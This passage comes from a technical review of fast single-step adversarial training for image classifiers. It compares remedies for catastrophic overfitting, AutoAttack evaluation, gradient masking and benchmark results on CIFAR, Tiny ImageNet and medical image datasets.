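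Missed collapses are more serious. The rule compares each reading only with the one before it, so a steady decline of less than 10 points per check never triggers it. If 20 batches of PGD training fail to restore the network, the next reading shows no new drop, so the method returns to RS-FGSM with the network still collapsed.

In the experiments, the method allowed training on the long schedule, where RS-FGSM alone always collapsed. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255.

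| Dataset and network | RS-FGSM, short schedule | RS-FGSM with PGD recovery | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.14% | 48.43% | 51.74% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 46.36% | 51.01% | 54.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 27.50% | 28.61% | 26.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 19.96% | 20.05% | 21.62% |

Most of the gain probably comes from the longer training schedule that recovery allows. Training took 28 minutes on the first network, compared with 12 for the short RS-FGSM run and 166 for PGD training.

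Li and colleagues tested whether a recovered network was robust to attacks other than PGD by attacking it in several ways immediately after it recovered. Its accuracy was 40.22% under PGD-10 and 38.68% under FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The recovered robustness therefore doesn't seem to be limited to PGD.

The recovery method can also be followed by PGD training. In one run, a ResNet-18 trained for 70 epochs with the recovery method at a budget of 4/255, then switched to PGD at 8/255 and stopped at epoch 78. It reached 53.09% in 41 minutes. Full PGD training with the same change of budget reached 52.14%, so the smaller early budget doesn't account for the whole gain.

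### Repairs without PGD

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, repaired collapsed networks with single-step attacks. Their method, FGSM-PCO, starts from the adversarial example x_old that it stored for the same image in the previous epoch. It computes the gradient sign g there and mixes the old example with a new one that is 2ε further along:

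$$x_{\text{train}} = \lambda\, x_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,(x_{\text{old}} + 2\varepsilon g) = x_{\text{old}} + 2(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon g$$

The weight λ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after an ordinary step of ε from x_old. As the second form shows, the mixture equals an attack step that shrinks as the network grows more confident. The step is ε when λ is 0.5, but only 0.1ε when a collapsed network is 95% confident, so that network trains on almost the same example as in the previous epoch.

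Wang and colleagues switched two collapsed runs to FGSM-PCO, which restored robustness in both. One was a plain FGSM run that collapsed on CIFAR-10 at epoch 16, and the other was an FGSM-MEP run that collapsed on Tiny ImageNet at epoch 50. However, FGSM-PCO also penalizes differences between the network's outputs, and such penalties alone can prevent the collapse at this budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mixing contributes.

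Zhao and colleagues borrowed repairs from research on backdoor attacks. After a collapse, they trained the network on clean images for one epoch and then resumed adversarial training. They compared five versions of this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows each version's final accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by the number of runs out of three that remained stable.

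| Repair | RS-FGSM | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) |
| Fine-tune all layers | 15.11% (3) | 20.15% (3) |
| Fine-tune only the first layers | 0.00% (0) | 20.75% (1) |
| Randomize and freeze the first layers, fine-tune the rest | 15.22% (3) | 20.78% (1) |
| Randomize the first layers, fine-tune all layers | 15.28% (3) | 21.04% (3) |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 14.93% (3) | 18.50% (3) |

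The fine-tuning can't teach robustness directly, because clean images contain no attack. It apparently moves the network out of the state in which FGSM fails, so that adversarial training can make it robust again. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return, although most of the repaired runs in the table stayed stable. The repaired RS-FGSM networks were less robust than networks trained with N-FGSM, which reached 19% to 23% robust accuracy at this budget in other experiments without collapsing.

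For a more lasting remedy, they looked at the weights. Collapsed networks had a few weights that were far from their layer's average magnitude m, so they penalized each convolutional weight w by approximately

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-m|}{m} - 10\right)|w-m|$$

A weight five times the average magnitude has an exponential factor of e⁻⁶, or about 0.002, while one twelve times the average has a factor of e, or about 2.7, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. All three runs stayed stable with each base method, reaching 15.70% with RS-FGSM and 22.21% with FGSM-MEP. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping the outlying weights was unstable.

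### Where the weights go during a collapse

Pan's repair starts from a moving average of the weights, which many training recipes already keep. After each batch, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

This average changes slowly. The new weights make up 4.9% of it after 100 batches and 17% after a full epoch of 383 batches. Weight averaging also makes networks that have not collapsed more robust. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%.

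Pan saved both the current and averaged weights every 100 batches during a plain FGSM run. Before testing each average, Pan recomputed the network's normalization statistics, because averaged weights with outdated statistics scored no better than chance. The averaged weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed.

The averaged weights sometimes collapse too. In the public benchmark logs, they collapsed in four of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could recover from the logs, the averaged weights collapsed within 29 epochs.

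To see what lay between the two sets of weights, Pan moved from the average to the current weights in a straight line:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness under PGD-10, mostly once α passed 0.6 to 0.8. The collapsed end of each of these paths did not have a lower training loss than the robust end.

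Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so if the loss is flat in that direction, it doesn't push the weights back. This explains why a collapsed network doesn't recover by itself, and why no barrier prevents the collapse.

The 7.5% figure understates how much the loss changes. The training recipe uses strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss on ten classes above about 1.5 even for a perfect network, while random guessing gives 2.3. If Pan measured this smoothed loss, a change of 7.5% is between a seventh and about a fifth of the range between those values. The loss does respond to the collapse, though much less than robustness does.

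Pan's argument for why the average survives also has a gap. It treats the drift as random noise that accumulates in the weights but cancels in their average. Suppose each batch adds an independent random step with variance σ² to a weight. After T batches, the weight has a variance of σ²T and the average of its positions so far has a variance of about σ²T/3, so the drift accumulates in the average too. Averaging cancels the noise only if the weights keep moving around a fixed robust centre, in which case the drift doesn't accumulate.

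The weight average changes slowly, which is enough to explain why it stays robust for the first few hundred batches after the collapse. This can't explain why the average is still robust in a run where the weights stay collapsed for 20 epochs, because by then only about 2% of it comes from before the collapse. Averaging the collapsed weights must itself produce a robust network in that case.

The drift also seems to involve much of the network. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored their earlier values, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. He et al. had found a single channel that carried most of a collapsed network's resistance to FGSM, but removing that channel would not necessarily restore robustness to PGD.

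### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's reset rule replaces all the weights at once:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images and record the best value so far.
2. If the latest value is more than 8 points below the best, replace the weights with their moving average.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow at most five in total.

The rule needs no extra computation if training already runs this test to choose its final weights. Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but it fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse.

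Pan's clean-anchored training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the rule. With the rule's resets, all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, which puts the method near the top of its benchmark.

These four runs are weaker evidence for the reset than they seem, because the rule reset the weights in only one of them. That was the run on the third seed, which had three or four resets (Pan gives both figures). The second seed had collapsed without the rule and finished at 50.40% with it, but no reset took place, so the rule can't have rescued that run. The random numbers probably differed between the two runs, since Pan notes that adding measurements to the code can change which seeds collapse.

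The control experiments provide better evidence. Each figure below is the AutoAttack accuracy of one run.

| Version | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| Threshold of 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
| Threshold of 10 points, third seed | 7.94% |
| Threshold of 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |
| Reset at epoch 18 without a check, third seed | 49.99% |
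| Weak continuous pull towards the average | 50.45%, 50.29%, 50.39%, 7.14%, 50.11% |
| Stronger continuous pull | 8.15% |

The third seed gives the clearest comparison. With thresholds of 8 and 10 points, training was identical up to epoch 18. The 8-point threshold triggered a reset in the first bad epoch, and the run finished at 50.61%. The 10-point threshold triggered a reset one epoch later, and the run never recovered. Pan attributes this to an average that already contained too much of the collapsed weights. Their share could have grown from 17% to 32% in the extra epoch, but in the interpolation experiment the model stayed robust with an even larger share.

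Resetting the weights to their average at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, so the reset is what restores the network, and the check only determines when it happens. A threshold that is too low causes unnecessary resets but reduces accuracy only slightly, so a low threshold is safer. Pulling the weights gently towards their average throughout training was less reliable. In the run that failed, the signal controlling the pull did not respond to a slow decline.

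The rule doesn't work in every run. In another experiment, the network collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its resets and finished at about 7.5%. Removing the limit on resets raised this only to 15.14%.

Resets don't fix plain FGSM training either, because the averaged weights soon lose robustness too. With the reset rule, plain FGSM reached 38.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used only weight averaging and the best checkpoint, without resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. The rule needs a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and Pan had to tune that method's penalty coefficients separately for each dataset.

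There were also few runs. Even with a true failure rate of 53%, four runs in a row would all succeed about 5% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the rule never triggered in the main runs, so those results measure only the underlying method's performance.

### When the validation check misses a collapse

Every method in this section depends on a robustness check, and Pan found two collapsed networks that passed the usual one. The first had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD directions was 0.055, so a check that also used this cosine would have rejected the network.

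The second was the unprotected run on the second seed. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high and ended at 59.2%, and its cosine was a healthy 0.854, but 50-step PGD and AutoAttack broke the model on the test images. The reset rule would not have triggered in this run because the number it monitors never fell.

PGD-10 may have become too weak to expose the collapse, as the three-step attack had in the plain FGSM run. This is at least as likely as Pan's explanation that the network had memorized the validation distribution, because the validation images were not in the training set and the comparison also changes the attack from PGD-10 to PGD-50. A high cosine doesn't rule out a weakened PGD-10, since the same misleading gradients could send FGSM and PGD-10 in similar directions.

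ELLE's unstable CIFAR-10 results in the benchmark by Pan and Yao support the same conclusion. Its test accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack varied widely between the three runs. At least one network therefore appeared robust under PGD-10 on the test images but was not. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images before accepting the final weights would probably have revealed the failure.

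## Which remedies hold up under strong attacks?

Most remedies hold up under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, but a few are much less robust than their PGD accuracy suggests. In a controlled comparison from 2026, N-FGSM, GradAlign, FGSM-PGI and LIET all kept 48% to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. ELLE and the step-checking method of Kim and colleagues each lost more than 13 points when AutoAttack replaced 50-step PGD. NuAT worked on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. No single-step method did better on CIFAR-10 than multi-step training with weight averaging.

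### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to two main causes. PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and it usually maximizes cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, needs no tuning and runs four attacks:

1. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.
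2. A second APGD attack uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.
4. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*, changes square patches at random positions. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

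The second attack's loss solves a problem with cross-entropy. Let z be the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third largest. The basic form of the new loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose the outputs are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The second class then has a probability of about 1.8%, so the cross-entropy gradient is not zero. Multiplying every output by 100 leaves all the network's decisions unchanged, but the second class's probability becomes about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, and PGD can't change the input. The DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5 in both cases. The targeted version that AutoAttack uses has a slightly different denominator, but scaling the outputs doesn't change it either.

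The table shows the accuracy of five published CIFAR-10 networks under each of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Training method or defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| RS-FGSM | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Margin maximization | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
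| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first two networks, the three gradient-based attacks give similar accuracies, and Square Attack is the weakest. The RS-FGSM network comes from Wong and colleagues, who had reported 46.06% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack lowered that figure by less than three points.

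The margin-maximization network lost another eight points of accuracy to the targeted attack, mainly because the attack aimed at specific wrong classes. Changing the loss had little effect, since an untargeted attack with the DLR loss left accuracy at 50.26%, almost the same as with cross-entropy.

The last network's activation function makes its outputs jump as the image changes. Square Attack did far more damage than any gradient-based attack, which is the warning sign of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described.

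Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks had lower accuracy than originally published, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so a defence that scores well may still fail against a stronger attack designed for it.

### How wide a gap is normal?

AutoAttack finds errors that PGD misses even in soundly trained networks, so accuracy is normally somewhat lower under AutoAttack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-10 and measured 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 with five restarts and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a gap of 5.1 points. The gap stayed between 5.0 and 5.3 points at every strength of label smoothing up to 0.4.

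A weaker training attack can widen the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack without causing robust accuracy to collapse. When Pang and colleagues cut the training attack short on some images, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points under PGD-10, but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

Label smoothing is much riskier in single-step training. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, starting from uniform noise six times as large as the perturbation budget and clipping the result. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with very strong smoothing, well above what PGD training achieves.

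That 75% is implausible because the network trains mostly on random noise, which provides little robustness. The noise on each pixel value lies between −6ε and 6ε, and clipping moves most of these values to the edge of the budget regardless of the gradient. The gradient step changes the final value for only a quarter of the starting points. Averaged over all starting points, it moves a pixel value by ε/6, or 1.3 brightness levels at a budget of 8.

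Naseer and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient masking. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images, so the gradient there no longer points toward the adversarial examples further away. The effect was much smaller when they trained with a ten-step attack.

A gap of about five points on CIFAR-10 is therefore normal, while a gap of ten or more suggests that PGD is missing many adversarial examples. Masking is the most likely reason, but an untargeted attack can also miss errors that a targeted one finds, as happened with the margin-maximization network.

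### How the FastAT Benchmark compares the methods

Results from different papers are hard to compare because ordinary training settings can matter more than the choice of remedy. In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, a wide network trained with PGD reached 46.43% accuracy under AutoAttack with one common weight-decay setting and 52.19% with another.

Pan and Yao designed the FastAT Benchmark to remove such differences. They reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each with three random seeds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Every network had 18 layers and trained for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, and no extra training data.

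The shared recipe also includes label smoothing of 0.4 and weight averaging. Before training, Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny ImageNet, then kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images.

The table gives average accuracy for selected methods, with standard deviations across seeds for AutoAttack. The last row shows the weight-reset method, which Pan tested with four seeds under the benchmark's protocol.

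| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-50 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 25.82% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 31.90% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 21.18% | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
| RS-FGSM | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 27.32% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 30.35% | 24.86 ± 0.46% |
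| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 30.92% | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 26.34% | 21.21 ± 2.37% |
| Step checking (SSAT) | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 23.10% | 18.83 ± 0.73% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 21.63% | 14.41 ± 3.29% |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 31.85% | 26.29 ± 0.16% |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 32.44% | 26.64 ± 0.13% |
| Weight reset | 54.63% | 50.45 ± 0.20% | – | 27.15 ± 0.04% |

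PGD-AT is multi-step training without weight averaging, and PGD-AT-WA is the same training with it.

The ranking of methods depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, seven of the benchmark's single-step methods beat PGD-AT-WA under PGD-50, but none of the seven does under AutoAttack. LIET leads PGD-AT-WA by 1.8 points under PGD-50 and trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

For 18 of the 21 methods, the CIFAR-10 gap is between 3.7 and 6.3 points, which is close to what Pang and colleagues found in multi-step training. The shared label smoothing therefore doesn't seem to have caused severe masking in most of the single-step methods. PGD-AT has a smaller gap of 2.0 points, while ELLE and SSAT have larger gaps of 14.7 and 13.1 points.

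### ELLE: probably one masked network out of three

ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points on CIFAR-10 is so large that the average describes none of its runs well. Pan and Yao's summary figures make it possible to estimate what happened. Suppose that two of the three runs had accuracy a and the third had accuracy b. The mean and the sample standard deviation are then

$$m = \frac{2a+b}{3}, \qquad s = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = m + \frac{s}{\sqrt3}, \qquad b = m - \frac{2s}{\sqrt3}$$

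Applying this to each attack gives the following estimates, which are inferred from the averages rather than taken from published results for individual runs. CR (constraint relaxation) is another strong attack in the benchmark.

| Attack | Published result | Two better runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
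| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77% | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.0% | 3.3% |

The estimates are consistent with one another. The better runs' accuracy barely changes from PGD-10 to PGD-50 and then drops about five points under AutoAttack, as it does in sound networks. The worst run loses accuracy each time the attack gets stronger. If instead one run were good and two were bad, the good run would have 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, far above every other method in the benchmark.

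If this is right, ELLE is about as robust as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 when training succeeds, but its training is unreliable. The masked network would have scored only six points below the others under PGD-10 on the test images, which explains how selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 could have failed to reject it. The two unprotected runs in which Pan's own method collapsed showed the same pattern.

The CR attack would also have missed much of the problem. Its result is within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's for every other method on CIFAR-10, but the bad network would still have had 25% accuracy against it. Attacks that agree on sound networks may therefore still disagree on networks with masked gradients.

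### SSAT: a wide gap in every run

SSAT is the benchmark's name for the step-checking method of Kim and colleagues. Its gap on CIFAR-10 is almost as wide as ELLE's, but its results vary little between runs. With three runs and a standard deviation of 1.55 points, no run can be more than 1.8 points below the average. Every run therefore kept at least 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a single collapsed run can't explain the gap.

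SSAT trains on the shortest perturbation that the network misclassifies, so many of its training examples are weaker than full FGSM examples. Pang and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they cut the training attack short. Clean accuracy rose, PGD accuracy barely changed and AutoAttack accuracy fell. The margin-maximization network in Croce and Hein's comparison may be an even closer parallel. It was also trained on perturbations just long enough to reach a wrong class, and it was much weaker against targeted attacks. SSAT's gap could therefore come from errors towards classes that an untargeted attack doesn't reach. Separate results for each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help test this.

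On CIFAR-100, the gap between SSAT's PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy is only 4.3 points, but its AutoAttack accuracy of 18.83% is lower than that of every other method in the table except plain FGSM and NuAT. PGD-50 alone is enough to reveal this weakness. A narrow gap shows that the two attacks give similar accuracies, which also happens on networks with little robustness.

### NuAT: strong on CIFAR-10, weak elsewhere

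NuAT has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the benchmark's single-step methods on CIFAR-10, but it comes last on CIFAR-100 and second to last on Tiny ImageNet, ahead of only N-FGSM with AAER. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy falls from 25.37% under PGD-10 to 21.63% under PGD-50 and 14.41% under AutoAttack, whereas GradAlign's falls by only 0.3 points between PGD-10 and PGD-50. NuAT's clean accuracy also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 14.39 points. The drop under stronger attacks and the variation in clean accuracy both suggest gradient masking in at least one run.

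NuAT seems to fail differently on Tiny ImageNet. It reaches 15.08% under PGD-50 and 10.20% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap, but its clean accuracy is only 26.63%, compared with 47.50% for N-FGSM. The network has apparently learned too little to classify even clean images well. The nuclear-norm penalty may be too strong, since Pan's own method reached only 7.80% on Tiny ImageNet with its CIFAR-10 penalty weight.

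GAT, the same group's earlier output penalty, reaches 49.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 22.06% on CIFAR-100 and 11.33% on Tiny ImageNet, where its clean accuracy is among the highest. The penalty may be too weak there, or the single-step attack used in training may no longer challenge the network, but the averages aren't enough to tell which.

The other leading methods transfer better to Tiny ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, LIET reaches 19.88% accuracy, FGSM-PGI 19.55%, N-FGSM 18.79% and GradAlign 17.87%, compared with 19.77% for PGD-AT-WA. ELLE also trains reliably, reaching 18.81% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

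### Why plain FGSM scores 37%

Plain FGSM normally ends with almost no robustness, but it reaches 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark because the training recipe works as a form of early stopping. The averaged weights stay robust for a while after the current weights collapse, and checkpoint selection then picks a network from before the average collapses too. The score is therefore not evidence that the collapse is less serious than earlier work suggested.

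The benchmark's FGSM networks average 69.17% clean accuracy, close to the 71.14% of the plain FGSM network that Wong and colleagues stopped training early. Clean accuracy this low is typical of undertrained networks.

The same mechanism probably explains RS-FGSM's uneven results on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.33 points under both PGD-50 and AutoAttack, and the average gap between the two attacks is a typical 5.2 points. This suggests that checkpoint selection picked robust but undertrained networks from some runs, whereas for ELLE it picked a network with masked gradients.

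The benchmark's accuracy table therefore can't show which remedies prevented the collapse. Pan looked for it in the released training logs by searching for runs in which three things happened:

- Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stayed below 10% for the next three epochs.
- Accuracy under FGSM remained above 30%.

Eleven CIFAR-10 runs met this definition. For methods prone to collapse, training without weight averaging or keeping the final weights instead of the best checkpoint should give worse results than those in the table.

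### Which multi-step result is the fair reference?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT, and 14 of the 18 single-step methods in the benchmark beat PGD-AT's 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But the single-step methods use weight averaging, while PGD-AT doesn't. The same multi-step training reaches 50.49% with averaging, and that 6.2-point difference is not due to the number of attack steps.

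Even without averaging, 44.33% is low for multi-step training. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% by training a ResNet-18 with PGD-10, and they also chose the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy. They used a different learning-rate schedule and no label smoothing, so the benchmark's shared recipe may work poorly for PGD training without averaging.

The best single-step methods in the original benchmark come close to PGD-AT-WA but rarely beat it. NuAT is 0.4 points behind on CIFAR-10, and LIET is 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100. LIET leads by 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is less than the variation between seeds.

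### Where the reset method ranks

Pan's reset method has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any single-step method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10, which is 0.35 points above NuAT and effectively equal to PGD-AT-WA. It leads PGD-AT-WA by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.7 points on Tiny ImageNet, where it reaches 20.47%.

These leads are small. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, that choice adds a standard error of 0.5 points. The error is smaller for the difference between two methods tested on the same images, since sound networks tend to fail on the same ones, but a lead of a few tenths of a point still might not carry over to new images.

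Tuning may also have helped. Pan chose the method's penalty weights separately for each dataset through small sweeps, but took the competing results from the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a nuclear-norm weight of 1.25 gave 27.15%, while a weight of 1.0 with the same second penalty gave 26.57%, slightly below LIET. A weight of 1.5 gave 27.12% in one run, so the high ranking doesn't depend on a single value. However, the published sweep scores are AutoAttack accuracies, and choosing the weights by those scores would have tuned the method to the test images. The main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet had no resets, so the ranking on those datasets reflects the underlying training method.

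Pan also checks whether the gain is genuine by comparing which images survive AutoAttack. These were largely the same across 16 healthy networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Pan's strongest network followed this pattern, at 0.85, while a collapsed one scored 0.39. This helps rule out masking, but it is weak evidence for a small improvement, because a measure based only on how hard the clean images are already reaches 0.79.

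Pan is also the benchmark's first author and a developer of LIET, the FGSM-UAP methods and the CR attack. The released code and logs let others check the results, and methods from other groups, such as NuAT and FGSM-PGI, score almost the same as LIET on CIFAR-10. LIET also has a subtler advantage because it already used weight averaging and a form of label smoothing, which are both part of the benchmark's recipe. N-FGSM, GradAlign and ELLE were tuned under different recipes, so retuning them could narrow the differences.

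## Do the remedies still work on other data, networks and perturbation sizes?

Several remedies that work on CIFAR-10 fail when the data or the network changes. The benchmark by Pan and Yao covered only 18-layer networks, ordinary photographs and perturbations of up to 8/255. In a wider comparison from 2026, GradAlign, ZeroGrad and N-FGSM all scored below 2% on tissue-sample images. Retuning makes only some methods work again, and attacks that change only a few pixels defeat most of the remedies even after tuning.

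### Six datasets, mostly with published settings

*SORA* provides the wider comparison, testing its own method against 11 other single-step methods on six datasets. Four contain ordinary photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The other two are medical: PathMNIST, which has small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and TissueMNIST, which has greyscale images of kidney cells in eight. The paper used a perturbation budget of 8/255 except on TissueMNIST, where it used 3/255 to keep the changes hard to see.

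The experiments used two closely related 18-layer networks (PreActResNet-18 and ResNet-18), the much wider WideResNet-28-10, and SENet-18, which learns how much weight to give each channel. They also included a small vision transformer. Most results are averages over three seeds, but the ImageNet-100 results come from a single run.

Each method largely kept its published CIFAR settings, so the comparison tests how well the methods work without retuning. SORA was tuned on PathMNIST, so TissueMNIST is a fairer test.

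The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack. "Free training" is the older method of Shafahi and colleagues, which uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 43.63% | 0.77% | 15.51% |
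| ZeroGrad | 43.05% | 0.00% | 1.21% | 0.01% |
| MultiGrad | 43.33% | 43.85% | 24.94% | 15.92% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 7.13% | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 45.26% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 16.89% | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 44.96% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| Free training | 42.23% | 44.28% | 31.62% | – |
| PGD-10 training | 46.15% | 47.17% | 50.70% | 48.56% |

### The two medical datasets give different winners

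Five of the single-step methods in the table scored below 18.64% on PathMNIST, the accuracy from labelling every test image with the most common class. SORA and ELLE did best, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between seeds. On SENet-18, ELLE reached 39.88% and SORA 34.76%. Free training came within four points of SORA on PreActResNet-18.

On PathMNIST, the single-step methods were all far behind PGD-10 training, which beat SORA by 15 points, compared with 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Testing with PGD-10 also overstates the robustness of the single-step methods on PathMNIST. SORA's accuracy fell from 43.56% under PGD-10 to 35.54% under AutoAttack, and N-FGSM's fell from 18.84% to 1.90%, while that of PGD-10 training fell by less than four points.

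On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM was slightly more robust than SORA on all four convolutional networks, and on PreActResNet-18 it came within half a point of PGD-10 training. A perturbation budget that is safe on one dataset can cause a collapse on another. RS-FGSM and ZeroGrad lost all their robustness on TissueMNIST at 3/255, whereas even plain FGSM works on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255.

The TissueMNIST averages for GradAlign and MultiGrad combine very different runs. GradAlign's standard deviation was 21.91 points, which is consistent with one robust run at about 46% and two collapsed runs. MultiGrad's figures fit the same pattern.

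*SORA* attributes the difficulty of the medical datasets to fine textures, classes that lie close together and uneven class sizes. Uneven class sizes can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM did well on TissueMNIST, the more uneven of the two datasets. The smaller budget may have helped there, but no experiment varied these factors separately.

### The same data on a different network

On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad's robust accuracy fell from 43.05% with PreActResNet-18 to 0.00% with WideResNet-28-10. GradAlign stayed robust on the wide network there, but it averaged only 7.74% on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with one of three runs staying robust. N-FGSM's developers had already run into the same problem and had to raise GradAlign's weight for wide networks on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, they found no competitive setting for GradAlign at perturbation budgets of 6/255 or more.

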